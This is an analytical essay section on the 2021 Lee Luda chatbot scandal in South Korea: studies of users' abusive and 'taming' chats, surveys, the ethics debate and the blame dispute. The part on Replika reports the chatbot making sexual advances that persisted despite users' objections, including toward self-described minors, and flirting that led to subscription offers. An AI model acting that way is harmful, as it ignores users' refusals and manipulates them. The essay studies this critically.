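Some of the men who flirted with the 20-year-old female chatbot were clearly playing a dating game or trying to tame it. One posted his chat under a title about finally getting into a relationship with Luda after hundreds of attempts. But another user talked to Luda as his girlfriend, posted the exchange under the title "I love you" and gave no sign of testing anything. There were 89 romantic conversations and only 64 with a taming purpose, so at least 25 romantic ones had some other purpose or none. The real number must be higher, because many of the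 taming conversations were sexual rather than romantic.

### Warm in the chat, mocking on the forum

In the other paper, Cho and colleagues asked whether users meant what they wrote to Luda. They compared the user's tone in the chat with the tone of the post's title. If both were warm, they called the user authentic and positive. If the chat was warm but the title was negative or mocking, they called the user double-faced. In one example, the user tenderly comforts a crying Luda in the chat but boasts to the forum in the title about having had sex.

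Of the 639 posts, 104 (16.28 percent) were double-faced. Only 49 (7.67 percent) were authentic and positive. Another 82 (12.83 percent) were authentic but negative, often because a malfunction had annoyed the user, and 62 (9.70 percent) mainly expressed surprise. The annotators could not classify the remaining 342 posts, more than half of the total.

In the study's coding, mocking users outnumbered sincerely fond ones by two to one, but that ratio should be treated with caution. The label "double-faced" has a kappa of 0.452, the lowest for any kind of authenticity, and a second annotator would have confirmed it only about 54 percent of the time. The coding also makes sincere affection hard to detect, because a user who posted a warm chat under a neutral title counts as unknown. The researchers did not look for the opposite kind of insincerity, so a user who was harsh in the chat and friendly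 in the title would usually have counted as unknown too.

A post's title also may not show the user's real attitude. The researchers call the person in the chat the "in-dialogue self" and the person who writes the title the "real-world self". But a title on an anonymous forum is a performance, quite possibly more so than a private chat with a machine. A teenager who had been moved by Luda's sympathy might well post the chat with a crude joke as its title so that nobody would laugh at him. The coding would then wrongly treat what he said to Luda, rather than the joke, as the pretence.

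The companion paper also measured how much users revealed about themselves. In 54 percent of the conversations they revealed nothing. In 23.47 percent they expressed positive feelings or opinions, in 12.68 percent negative ones, and in 9.86 percent they gave only facts such as where they were. Double-faced users tended to express positive feelings or opinions, as expected, since the label requires warmth in the chat. When they revealed nothing, the conversation usually contained malicious questions about sexism or social issues.

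### One forum in one week

These percentages may not apply to Luda's users in general, mainly because users chose which conversations to post, and they chose them for an audience of fans. The small number of posters is a lesser problem. Even if a different person wrote each of the 639 posts, the posters would be only about 0.2 percent of the 320,000 users that Choi gives for early January. But a random sample of 639 would put the share of sexual conversations between roughly 11 and 17 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes.

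As with the screenshots of Luda's remarks, this selection can distort the results in both directions. A dull chat about the weather was unlikely to be posted, but some users must also have had sexual conversations they were too embarrassed to share.

The study's timing probably makes the users look better than they were later. The researchers chose the week because it fell after the board was founded and before an influx of trolls. It ended on 8 January, just as the harassment became national news, and Luda stayed online for several more days. So the sample mostly excludes people who came to the chatbot because they had read that others were abusing it.

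All 639 conversations in the study come from DC Inside, but the post that set off the controversy on 30 December appeared on a different forum, Arca Live. The low share of taming on DC Inside therefore does not show that reporters exaggerated what was happening on Arca Live.

The study may have filtered out the worst cases, including the taming guides that newspapers were writing about. To keep the conversations independent of one another, the researchers excluded every post with more than one screenshot. They also excluded images that were too long to read easily. Taming usually took a long conversation, and a user who wanted to show the forum how he had done it would need several screenshots.

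Cho and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They mainly aimed to develop categories that other researchers could use, and the posts were later used to build a dataset. The percentages are best read as describing one board in its first busy week.

### What server logs can show

A company's server logs include messages that users may not be proud of. No outside researcher has published an analysis of Luda's logs, but one exists for SimSimi, an older Korean chatbot that lets users teach it replies. For *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (2024), Song, Hong and colleagues worked with the company and obtained 6,254,261 exchanges in English from 168,305 users between 2019 and 2021.

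The researchers searched these exchanges for words typical of 14 topics. They took an initial passage of five exchanges on either side of each match, then merged neighbouring passages on the same topic. This produced 561,878 passages, of which 47.9 percent were about sex, 20.5 percent were small talk with the chatbot and 9.8 percent were about food. Offensive language appeared most often when a user was starting a sexual role-play.

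SimSimi's 47.9 percent is more than three times the share of sexual conversations in the Lee Luda Gallery, but this doesn't show that Luda's users were hiding most of theirs. The 47.9 percent is a share of only the passages that matched one of the chosen topics, and a passage about sex is not necessarily abusive. SimSimi also had no student persona, and its users in this sample wrote in English. It drew its answers from 141.6 million pairs that other users had taught it, so its own replies may have encouraged the subject.

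Even on a single service, the measured rate of harmful speech depends heavily on what researchers count. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) covers about 8.8 million messages from SimSimi users and puts the rate of harmful speech at 7.72 percent, compared with 1.39 percent in a collection of chats with ChatGPT. The researchers used automatic scores for toxicity, profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. They had no score for sexual content itself, so a politely worded sexual request would be counted as harmless. They also scored each message alone, which misses anything offensive only in context.

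Another problem is that their headline figure, 7.72 percent, equals the sum of the rates for the separate categories, although one message could count in several of them. "You are an idiot", for example, is both toxic and an insult. The share of messages with at least one harmful label must therefore be between 4.02 percent, the rate for toxicity, and 7.72 percent.

Older studies vary just as widely. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) reports abuse in about 5 percent of 600,000 conversations with American customers, most of it sexually explicit, and cites earlier work with rates of 11 and 30 percent. The researchers found the abuse by searching for keywords, which would miss anything phrased indirectly. The forum's 13.93 percent falls within this range, but that is weak confirmation because the range is so wide and the studies count different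 things. Comparing the forum's figure with the abuse rate that Scatter Lab reported in 2022 also requires checking whether Scatter Lab's rate counts messages, conversations or users.

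## Sexual abuse of a chatbot: user surveys and the argument over whether it wrongs anyone

Screenshots and logs show what people typed to a chatbot but little about who those people were. Questionnaires can supply some of that information. *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2021) used a national survey of 645 people to study who swears at chatbots or uses offensive words with them.

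### Who uses offensive language with chatbots

The researchers tested several possible explanations. One was ethical ideology, which psychologists usually divide into idealism (the belief that people can and should avoid harming others) and relativism (doubt that any moral rule applies everywhere). Others were social competence, or skill in dealing with other people, and how humanlike respondents found chatbots.

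Idealism significantly predicted offensive language, presumably because people who care more about avoiding harm use less of it. The more human a chatbot seemed to respondents, the more likely they were to use offensive words about acquaintances they disliked, ethnic groups and political parties.

But those targets are all third parties. Someone who complains crudely to a chatbot about a colleague is treating it as a confidant. So the finding doesn't show that a humanlike character draws abuse onto itself, and it has little bearing on the users who called Luda degrading sexual names.

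"Significant" also means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a sample of 645, a correlation of about 0.08 is significant by the usual standard, but a trait with that correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences between people. Idealism may matter much more than this, but its statistical significance is not evidence that it does.

The survey covered chatbot users in general. Luda was online for only three weeks, and the journal published the study seven months after the shutdown. Researchers need months to design a survey, run it and get it through peer review, so most of the answers probably concerned other chatbots.

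Respondents also had to report their own bad behaviour, which people tend to understate. Someone who likes to appear principled may agree with idealistic statements and deny swearing at a machine. Idealism would then be linked to less reported swearing even if everyone swore equally. Chat logs avoid this problem and can also reveal habits that people may not notice in themselves. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues*, for example, found that harmful messages were most concentrated around dawn.

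### Whether a chatbot can be a victim

According to Oh, users of Arca Live, the forum where posts about Luda first caused a scandal, disagreed about whether abusing the chatbot mattered. Some said that a chatbot is a lifeless algorithm with no real existence, so human laws can't apply to how people treat it. Others answered that a chatbot with some degree of intelligence deserves the same dignity and rights as a person.

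The claim about rights is weak in Luda's case. Luda 1.0 replied by selecting stored sentences, and nothing in that process resembles pain or humiliation. If Luda had written "stop, that hurts", it would have been reusing a message that a woman had once typed about something else.

If Luda could not suffer, there is a serious case that its abusers wronged nobody. Sexual harassment is wrong because it harms its target, who may feel afraid or humiliated, or have to leave a job. Someone typing obscenities into a program that returns the best-fitting sentence harms no such person. People also play murderers in video games and swear at their cars, and few think they have wronged anyone by doing so. On this view, the users who "tamed" Luda were playing a tasteless game, and their critics are trying to control what people fantasize about.

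In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) come close to this position when discussing assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They take it as obvious that an insult does not hurt the assistant. They argue that some of the abuse may be teasing, and quote Brahnam and De Angeli's description of users who turn a chatbot into a toy for practising sexual propositions. They also caution, on feminist grounds, that campaigns equating insults to Alexa with harassment of a woman could belittle what women go through, because women, unlike Alexa, have something to fear from harassment.

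Lima and Morisseau say outsiders cannot measure how common such insults are, because companies keep the conversations private. This is true of Siri and Alexa but less so of social chatbots, since Song and colleagues studied SimSimi's logs. People on the other side of the argument worry about a toy for practising sexual propositions.

### Practice for treating women badly?

Critics can accept that Luda felt nothing and still object to the habits its users were forming. Immanuel Kant argued similarly that people have no direct duties to a dog, but that a man who is cruel to dogs becomes hard in his dealings with people. By the same reasoning, a boy who spends his evenings ordering about a chatbot that plays a young woman, and usually gets an obliging answer, may come to expect the same from the women he meets.

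A 2019 UNESCO report, *I'd Blush If I Could*, raised a similar concern about voice assistants. Its title is the answer Siri once gave when a user called it a bitch. Oh draws on the report to argue that such answers create the illusion of a woman who tolerates and even invites harassment.

This argument depends on the claim that abusing a chatbot changes how people treat each other, and the evidence for that is thin. In one of two relevant studies that Lima and Morisseau discuss, De Angeli and Brahnam examined conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky. Insults and sexual comments were far more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between people, and the researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless. If users distinguish so clearly between chatbots and people, there is less reason to expect them to carry the habit over to people. But Lima and Morisseau point out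 that chats with people and chats with machines have become more alike since that study. Luda's users talked to it on Facebook Messenger, where many of them presumably also wrote to their friends.

In the other study, Strait and colleagues found that people who were abusive towards robots were also more often abusive in their tweets generally. This could mean that abuse spreads from machines to people, but it could equally mean that aggressive people are aggressive towards both. Strait and colleagues favoured the second explanation, attributing the abuse to individual antisocial tendencies.

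Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning some people to abuse a female chatbot and others to chat with it normally, then observing how both groups treat women over several months, though an ethics board might well refuse to approve the study. Lima and Morisseau call for controlled experiments and long-term studies. They compare the present worry to the fear that video games make players violent, which researchers have largely reassessed. But they also cite evidence that sexist content in games influences players' attitudes, so the comparison gives some support to the worry too.

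The evidence for harm is better when the abuse has an audience. In research by Ford and colleagues, men with strongly hostile attitudes to women were more likely to defend the existing gender order after sexist jokes than after neutral jokes or sexist material that wasn't meant to be funny. Lima and Morisseau reason that a private exchange with a machine is unlikely to reinforce a social norm in this way, but abuse in front of other people might.

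Many of Luda's abusers posted screenshots and guides on forums, so they did have an audience. If this research applies to Luda, the posts probably did more harm than the chats, and a user who kept an identical conversation private did less. This is an extrapolation, since Ford and colleagues measured opinions rather than behaviour and used jokes rather than chatbot screenshots.

Scholars of the case think the Korean setting made such an audience more dangerous. Oh connects the guides to Sora.net, a site at the centre of a huge revenge pornography case, and to the Nth Room case, in which men blackmailed women and exchanged exploitative videos on Telegram. The main organisers went to prison, but most of the users who shared the material escaped punishment. *From chatbot to sexbot*, an article for general readers by the media researcher Jul Parke in The African Mirror, also places Luda within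 a pattern of online sexual harassment. Parke borrows the term "networked misogyny" for the way social media amplifies campaigns against women who speak out. This history makes it plausible that the posts found a receptive audience, but it also makes it harder to blame Luda for any change in that audience, because the contempt existed before the chatbot.

Some critics would object to the contempt even if it never spread. For example, the user who ordered Luda to stop being a feminist was also insulting feminists, who are real people. No experiment can show whether that is wrong in itself. The user was apparently speaking for himself, which weakens a reply a defender could make, that novelists write worse things, because readers don't usually take a novelist's villain to speak for the author.

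### The women who wrote the sentences

Another objection does not depend on any theory about users' habits. Luda 1.0 took its replies from young women's private messages, so a user who steered it into sexual talk was reading sentences that real women had typed to someone else, many of them probably to a boyfriend. A woman who wrote something affectionate to her partner did not write it to please a stranger giving orders. On this argument, the user wrongs her even if she never finds out, much as someone would by reading out her love letters with the names removed.

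*Cyber-Intimacies* (2025), an essay on the philosophers' website Blog of the APA, distinguishes technologies that connect people with each other from those that people become intimate with directly. Luda 1.0 falls somewhere between the two, because users talked to a program whose words came from other people.

Scatter Lab removed messages that did not suit the persona, including, according to Oh, talk of military service and professional work. In Oh's account, the remaining messages reflected the role that young heterosexual women play with men they are interested in, and this helps explain why Luda could respond to sexual requests.

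The origin of the sentences is the best-supported factual premise in the dispute. It's less clear how many were sexual because, as Oh notes, the public never learned what the Science of Love conversations contained. As with the insults, many innocent sentences may have taken on a sexual meaning from the user's message.

The argument also implies that friendly chats with Luda were wrong, which critics of the users may not want to conclude. Friendly and obscene chats both used private sentences, although most of the women would surely mind the obscene use more. Users also had no obvious reason to know the source of the data before complaints about it became widespread around 10 January, so until then the blame for this particular wrong lies with Scatter Lab. Parke (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies*, names misogyny and "data extractivism", the practice of treating personal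 data as a raw material, among the wider problems that the case illustrates.

### Why Luda was a young woman

Parke writes mainly about synthetic intimacy, which is closeness to an artificial character that a company has built to simulate a human relationship. Users can form a parasocial attachment to such a character, one that it cannot return. Parke argues that Luda exploited these attachments and that its design as a young female companion was part of the problem. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) extend the criticism to AI companions in general, which they say can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design and a gendered appearance. Borau (2025), in *Deception, Discrimination, and Objectification*, also warns that female AI agents can reinforce stereotypes and the objectification of women.

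Oh examines the company's reasons for the persona in more detail. Choi Yaeji, Scatter Lab's chief product officer, told a broadcaster that the company had considered both male and female characters. She said the team expected to do better with a female one because most of its developers were women, and that the main target audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties.

Oh finds this unconvincing because the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men, and because choosing a persona to suit consumers' tastes still turns femininity into a selling point. Oh also objects that the company's later ethics checklist covers sexual harassment in a single vague sentence.

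Choi Yaeji's account differs from that of Kim, who had said the female version came first because of the development schedule. Both could be true, since a team of mostly women might well finish a female character first. If the company was aiming at girls and women, it probably did not intend to build a fantasy for men. But it could still have built one by accident, and Oh's criticism of the result does not depend on the developers' intentions.

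Oh asks whether a female persona attracts more abuse than a male one but leaves the question open, because a close reading of one company's statements can't answer it. The nearest experimental evidence is in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025). Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates, and tended to exploit AI partners with a female label. This supports the idea that a label alone can affect how people treat a machine. But exploiting a partner in a game is very different from sexual harassment, and Luda's users saw much more than a gender label.

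*Ideal technologies, ideal women* found that users with Replika "girlfriends" wanted them to obey their training and be empathetic, but also to seem independent by being sassy and sexually assertive. The researchers interpret this as an old fantasy of male control over both women and machines. It resembles the "taming" of Luda on Korean forums, where part of the fun was apparently getting a lifelike character to give in. Because the study looked at people with artificial girlfriends, it can't show how they would have treated a male character.

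Parke prefers to see a chatbot as the joint product of its makers and its users, and wants regulators to require moderation of abusive users as well as transparency and consent. This is sensible, but her article for general readers repeats the mistaken claim that users "trained" Luda with toxic language.

### What a chatbot should answer

A company can change how compliant a chatbot is without changing its gender or redesigning the character. Most companion chatbots seem to be compliant. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation tool to score dialogues for harm and find the first turn that scored above 0.5. Users started the harmful talk far more often than chatbots did. The chatbots then played along in roughly 60 to 70 percent of sexual and violent cases and in about 45 percent of harassment cases.

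Lima and Morisseau argue that such replies can make abuse seem normal, even though the replies reflect a choice by the developers. Scatter Lab's developers did not write Luda's individual replies, but they decided which sentences to keep in the database and what the scoring model should reward.

Several companies have tried the opposite approach. In March 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an Alexa feature that answers an insult by explaining why it is sexist. Lima and Morisseau expect this to backfire, because people who feel controlled often assert their freedom by doing what they were told not to. Their evidence is indirect, since the study they cite was of 1,486 Chinese students who found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising, not of people abusing a chatbot.

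The survey by Park and colleagues suggests that users differ in how they want a chatbot to respond to offensive language. More idealistic respondents liked it to intervene actively, while more relativistic ones preferred it merely to react. In *You Just Said*, a Korean experiment by Park, Song and Kim (2026), an AI took a milder approach than lecturing and repeated people's toxic remarks back to them during a spoken debate. More repetition made them more aware of their language and changed their behaviour, with differences between age groups. The experiment concerned hostile language in debates, so it is unclear whether the method would work on users who enjoy hearing their obscenities repeated.

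### Advances from the chatbot

Reviews of Replika show that a conversation can turn sexual even when the user doesn't want it to, though the accounts from the Korean forums can give the opposite impression. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews from the US Google Play Store, written between 2017 and 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers rejected 240 as false alarms.

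The remaining 800 complaints make up 2.3 percent of the negative reviews. The readers checked only the reviews the model had flagged, so they would not have found complaints it missed. The study does not indicate how often Replika made unwanted advances, because most users never write a review.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the behaviour persisted despite their objections. Another 106 described unwanted exchanges of photos, and 93 described flirting that led to an offer of a paid subscription. One reviewer told the app to act as a brother so that it would not flirt, but it still did. At least 21 reviewers said they were minors.

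The timing suggests that the product's design was a cause. Complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's characters gained the ability to send selfies, including erotic ones from female characters. They peaked at 2.97 percent of a month's reviews when male characters gained the same ability. The researchers date this peak to December 2023 in one place, but their data end two months earlier and their timeline lists the new feature under December 2022, so the year must be a mistake. In early 2023 the company restricted erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority intervened, and complaints fell significantly. Press coverage may also have affected the number of complaints, but it doesn't explain the subscription offers, which were part of the app.

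From August 2021 Replika ran on a model that the company had fine-tuned on user feedback, so users who rewarded sexual replies may have indirectly made them more common for everyone else. Luda 1.0 was not trained on user feedback in this way.

Namvarpour and colleagues define harassment as behaviour that the recipient finds unwelcome and that makes them feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Under this definition, a chatbot can harass a person without intending anything, but users can't harass Luda, however vicious their intentions, because it has no feelings.

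Luda 1.0 could also have made unwanted advances to users. Its matching model might have answered a friendly message with a flirtatious sentence, particularly as so much of its data came from couples. The study of 639 posted conversations sorted them mainly by what the user wrote and did not count how often Luda turned them sexual, so nobody outside the company knows how often this happened to its mostly teenage users.

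## The Korean public debate over who was responsible

The screenshots of January 2021 started an argument over who was to blame. Some commentators blamed Scatter Lab, while others blamed Luda's users or Korean society in general. A few worried less about the chatbot than that public anger might harm a young industry.

### The case against the company

Lee Jae-woong criticised Scatter Lab on 9 January, when he posted the screenshot about lesbians. He wrote that "the company that provided a service below the level of social consensus" was a bigger problem than the users who abused Luda. He argued that Scatter Lab should have filtered out discrimination from the start and corrected any bias in its training data, even if it had not foreseen the misuse. Choi also quotes him as saying, "It is unacceptable to shift responsibility onto AI software logic or training data."

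Lee Jae-woong was a technology entrepreneur who had founded Daum and run Socar, the company behind the mobility service Tada. He wanted Scatter Lab to suspend Luda, go through a "social audit" on discrimination and hatred, and then resume the service. As Choi reports it, the proposal left open who would carry out the audit and what Luda would have to do to pass.

Jeon Chang-bae, chairman of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, also thought the firm was fundamentally responsible. He told Lee of The Korea Times that deep learning can produce unpredictable results, so the developers should have run enough simulations and beta tests before opening Luda to the public. Scatter Lab had tested Luda for about six months, so the complaint must be about how well it tested. The published remarks support Jeon, since several were replies to blunt questions about lesbians, Black people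 or disability, and a tester could have asked such questions in an afternoon.

Kim Jong-yoon defended the company by saying that it had expected abuse and that no list of keywords could block all of it. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a faultless chatbot, but a company that expects abuse has more reason to prepare for it. If it knows its filter will miss some abuse, it can limit the number of users or exclude teenagers until it has a better filter.

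### Did Luda only repeat what Koreans say?

Namgung Whon, then chief executive of Kakao Games, defended Luda on Facebook on 11 January, the day Scatter Lab announced the suspension. According to Bu's *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*, he wrote that Luda had "merely exposed the hatred and discrimination that clearly exist in the current generation" and that if anyone should reflect, "it is not the AI but society itself".

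This argument has some merit, because switching off a chatbot doesn't change anyone's opinion of lesbians, and private messages may reveal attitudes that people hide in public. Namgung also argued that the right standard depends on the character. He would not accept such answers from an AI teacher or counsellor, but Luda was only a character that had learned from conversations among teenagers and people in their twenties.

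Lee Jae-woong had already accepted that AI is imperfect and reflects the level of its society, but he thought that a company must still keep it from expressing the kinds of discrimination that society has agreed to reject. On this view, the company was responsible for the prejudiced remarks it sent to hundreds of thousands of people, even if the prejudice came from the data.

The premise that Luda reflected society is also weaker than either man assumed. Young women's private messages were not a cross-section of Korean opinion, and sentences that became offensive only as answers to a user's question are weak evidence of a generation's prejudices. Namgung's argument applies better to the reported racial slur.

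His distinction between characters is also questionable because most of Luda's users were teenagers, who may well care more about a friend's opinions than a teacher's.

### The users as culprits

People who blamed the users could argue that the abuse was deliberate, since someone had written a guide to turning the chatbot into a "sex slave". The company also seems to have put some of the burden on users. Choi and Hong cite a Seoul Shinmun article of 8 January with a headline in which the developer asks for "self-purification", presumably by Luda's users. Jeon held the firm responsible for the launch but also wanted schools to teach children about the misuse of technology, partly because many of them will become developers.

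Some of the blame placed on users was mistaken, because Luda 1.0 did not learn from them. Im (2021) still wrote on 1 February, in the Korea Herald feature *K-pop stars subjected to sexual objectification online*, that users had taught Luda vulgar language against women. Users were responsible for what they typed, including their questions, but Scatter Lab was responsible for what was in the database and for letting Luda send it.

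Lee Jae-woong's ranking, which puts the company first, also makes practical sense. Luda had over 750,000 users, and asking them to behave better could not have reached them all, but Scatter Lab could change the product for everyone at once. The abusers are still just as much at fault, and whether they wronged the chatbot itself is a separate question.

### Would an outcry choke a young industry?

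Namgung also saw a debate about AI rules beginning and feared that such rules would stifle innovation "again". He wrote that Luda was just one of many AI characters to come and a very attractive start, and he applauded the company for launching it.

At its strongest, his argument is that early products in any new industry have flaws, many of which firms discover only after release. Rules that politicians write in anger at one chatbot will apply to every later one, and they are hardest on small firms without a legal department. Others in the industry had similar fears. One headline in Choi and Hong's study mentions concerns about "shackles" on new industries.

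A few weeks later, civic groups gave nearly the opposite account, saying that businesses were adopting AI without scrutiny and that South Korea had no rules on AI or automated decisions. Choi and Hong point out that lawsuits and disputes over legality can also discourage innovation. They recommend practical development rules and ethics training to help companies manage that risk, a conclusion that could appeal to both sides.

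The events of January 2021 fit this view better than Namgung's. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda under public pressure, not on the orders of an AI regulator, while the authorities were looking into possible breaches of an existing privacy law. Clear rules on reusing customers' messages might have spared the company some of that trouble, but they would not have stopped Luda from insulting people.

On 13 January, two days after Namgung's post, his firm's parent company, Kakao, which operates KakaoTalk, announced four principles against hate speech on its own platforms. The National Human Rights Commission welcomed them. Choi and Hong do not claim that Luda prompted the announcement, and a large company would probably need more than a few days to agree on such principles.

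### What the newspapers wrote about

To measure how the debate developed, Choi and Hong searched the portal Naver for articles containing both "Luda" and "chatbot" from 15 June 2020 to 9 February 2021 and found 1,553. They kept the 963 that Naver hosts on its own news pages, because the newspapers' sites have different layouts and would have been harder to process. They then removed 78 duplicates and news round-ups and 36 articles of fewer than 500 characters. Of the remaining 849, they set aside six that appeared before the controversy, leaving 843.

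They sorted these with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. LDA treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each article as a mixture of topics:

probability of a word in an article = sum over all topics of (share of the topic in the article × probability of the word in the topic)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article is 70 percent about a lawsuit and 30 percent about ethics. If "consent" makes up 4 percent of the words in the lawsuit topic and 1 percent in the ethics topic, its predicted share of the article's words under LDA is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 percent. The software works backwards from the actual words to find the topics and shares that best explain them.

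Choi and Hong divided the controversy into three phases and fitted a separate LDA topic model to each. They tried between 2 and 15 topics and chose the number with the best coherence score, which measures how well a topic's main words belong together. They ran LDA repeatedly because its results vary somewhat between runs. They settled on five topics for the first phase, four for the second and seven for the third, and named each topic based on its main words and typical articles.

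The table totals these 16 topics by the broader issues Choi and Hong distinguish. It lists the suspension separately because articles about it touched on several issues.

| Issue | 8–12 January | 13–15 January | 16 January–9 February | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, sexual harassment and AI ethics | 142 (42%) | 103 (40%) | 87 (35%) | 332 (39%) |
| Personal data | 112 (33%) | 140 (55%) | 146 (59%) | 398 (47%) |
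| The suspension | 86 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 86 (10%) |
| Conflict between men and women | 0 | 13 (5%) | 14 (6%) | 27 (3%) |
| All articles | 340 | 256 | 247 | 843 |

Within a week, personal data had overtaken the insults and sexual harassment as the main subject of coverage. The largest topic, with 140 articles, was Scatter Lab's decision to discard Luda's database and model. In the last phase, 66 articles covered the class action and 42 covered privacy rules for AI developers, compared with 24 on regulating discrimination by AI. By then, coverage had fallen from about 85 articles a day just after the suspension to about 10.

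The data complaint led to an investigation, a lawsuit and a public apology, which kept giving newspapers something to report, while Luda could make no more remarks after it went offline. The shift in coverage towards privacy therefore doesn't show that journalists or their readers had come to think privacy more important than hate speech.

The counts are even less informative about who people blamed, because Choi and Hong's software kept only the nouns. In Korean, "the company is responsible" and "the company is not responsible" can contain the same nouns and differ only in the verb, so the model treats them the same. "Responsibility" is one of the main words in a topic of 77 articles about the need for AI ethics. A typical headline in that topic contrasts people in the industry who wanted ethical AI with others who thought that humans should reflect first. Lee Jae-woong and Namgung disagreed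 in roughly this way, and both sides of their disagreement fall under the same topic.

The method also counts each article only towards its strongest topic, so the invented article above would add nothing to the total for ethics. Removing duplicates leaves rewritten agency reports in the data, so one reporter's choice of subject can be counted several times. To measure blame, researchers would have to read a sample of the articles and record whom each speaker holds responsible.

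### What readers' comments add

Kim and Kim came closer to capturing public opinion by including comments as well as news. They used automated language analysis on material about Luda to learn what people expected and feared from AI. They found that the public's main concern about data was how companies collect it and what it contains. Based on a qualitative analysis of the literature, they attributed such concerns mainly to greater AI literacy, which the complicated ethical issues around Luda had helped to produce.

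The first result ranks only people's concerns about data, so it doesn't show that data worried them more than discrimination or sexual abuse did. It fits the news study, but the two are not independent, because people who comment on an article usually respond to what the journalist chose to write about.

The explanation is more speculative. People may have begun to ask about training data once they understood that chatbots need it, but even people who know little about AI can be upset that a company has reused messages to a boyfriend. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to measure how much people knew about AI before and after the scandal and compare that with their worries.

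Comments are also a poor sample of public opinion, because most readers never write one and those who do may be angrier than the rest. A survey asking a random sample of Koreans to divide the blame among the company, the users and society would have been more useful than either study.

### Fan fiction, deepfakes and a quarrel between men and women

The dispute over Luda's abusers soon became part of a wider debate about sexual violence online. On 13 January, Ock (2021) reported in *Calls mount to punish deepfake porn involving female celebrities* that the Luda controversy was fuelling arguments about the sexualisation of celebrities and the use of AI for cybercrime. Two petitions on the website of the Blue House, the presidential office, were drawing huge support. The office formally responded to any petition with more than 200,000 signatures.

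The earlier petition, from 11 January, asked the government to punish people who produce or read "real person slash". This is fan fiction about real people, usually romances between members of the same boy band. Some of it is explicit and includes rape, and some of the singers are minors. The petition had over 178,000 signatures by the afternoon of 13 January and more than 216,000 by 1 February.

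The other petition appeared on 13 January and concerned deepfake pornography, in which software puts a person's face on another person's body in a sexual video. Ock cites research by the Dutch firm Deeptrace that found nearly a quarter of the women targeted were South Korean musicians or K-pop singers. The petitioner called deepfakes a form of sexual assault and asked for investigations and heavy punishment. More than 253,000 people signed within hours, and the total passed 383,000 by 1 February. DW gives two dates for the petition, one just before Luda's suspension and one two days after it. Ock's report, published on 13 January, supports the later date.

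Sources disagree about how closely the fan-fiction petition was connected with Luda. Choi and Hong present it as something like a counter-petition that gained attention after people had criticised the men who sexualised Luda, but they also say it had little direct connection with the chatbot. Lim, in *"Idol Sexual Exploitation" vs "Just Fanfiction" What Is 'Alpes'*, traces the row to an Instagram post of 9 January by the rapper Son Simba and does not mention Luda. The dates fit both accounts, because the sexual abuse of Luda had become national news on 8 January. Luda probably helped draw attention to the petition, but nothing in these reports shows that it caused anyone to write it.

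The two sides then argued over which kind of abuse was worse. Im reports that users of mostly male websites called the fan fiction sexual harassment. On 19 January the politician Ha Tae-keung asked the police to investigate 110 accounts and compared the stories to the Telegram sex abuse case. Users of mostly female websites rejected the comparison and called the campaign a "backlash". Lim quotes one person who argued that the fiction had no actual victim.

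Some of the users who abused Luda had made the same argument about a lifeless algorithm. The argument is weaker for fan fiction, because the characters are real people who can read it. Son Simba said the explicit language in a story about him had shocked him. Accusing either side of hypocrisy on this basis would be unfair, because nobody has shown that the same individuals changed their minds between the two cases. Son Simba, for example, condemned both the fan fiction and deepfakes.

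Leif-Eric Easley, a professor of international studies at Ewha, a women's university in Seoul, saw Luda and deepfakes as parts of one problem. He told DW that sexism and the objectification of women "remain endemic in Korean society", and that manipulating female digital characters can further enable such behaviour. The signatures show that several hundred thousand people wanted harsher treatment of deepfakes, but they cannot confirm Easley's view because they don't show what the signers thought about Luda.

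From June 2020, South Korean law punished deepfake pornography with up to five years in prison, or seven if the offender did it for profit. The problem still grew, and *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024) describes a later wave that affected students, teachers, soldiers and journalists. Protesters in Seoul accused the state of being an accomplice.

### The petition to the human rights commission

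On 3 February 2021, five civic groups took the Luda case to the National Human Rights Commission. They included a committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society, the public interest law centre of the People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, and a coalition campaigning for an anti-discrimination law (Lee, *"Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology"... Civic Group Files Complaint*).

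The civic groups argued that Luda had violated individuals' rights and was a typical example of how the abuse of AI can harm human rights. They blamed the state as well as the company, saying that recent changes to the data laws had allowed businesses to make wide commercial use of personal information without consent. Ock (2021), in *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*, also quotes their complaint that nothing in Korean law or administration protected citizens' rights against such technology.

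They asked the commission to recommend compensation for people whose data Scatter Lab had used without consent, along with several policies:

- impact assessments and audits of AI systems
- an equality act, as a basis for regulating discrimination by AI
- a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions
- stricter rules on pseudonymised data and consent
- guidelines for companies that use AI

Lee Jae-woong had also linked Luda to the anti-discrimination bill proposed by the lawmaker Jang Hye-young, which he argued should bar AI interviewers, chatbots and news services from learning or expressing discrimination. The case for legislation is stronger for AI interviewers, because a biased one can keep an applicant from getting a job. Luda insulted people but made no decisions about them, so a law against discriminatory decisions might not have covered its remarks.

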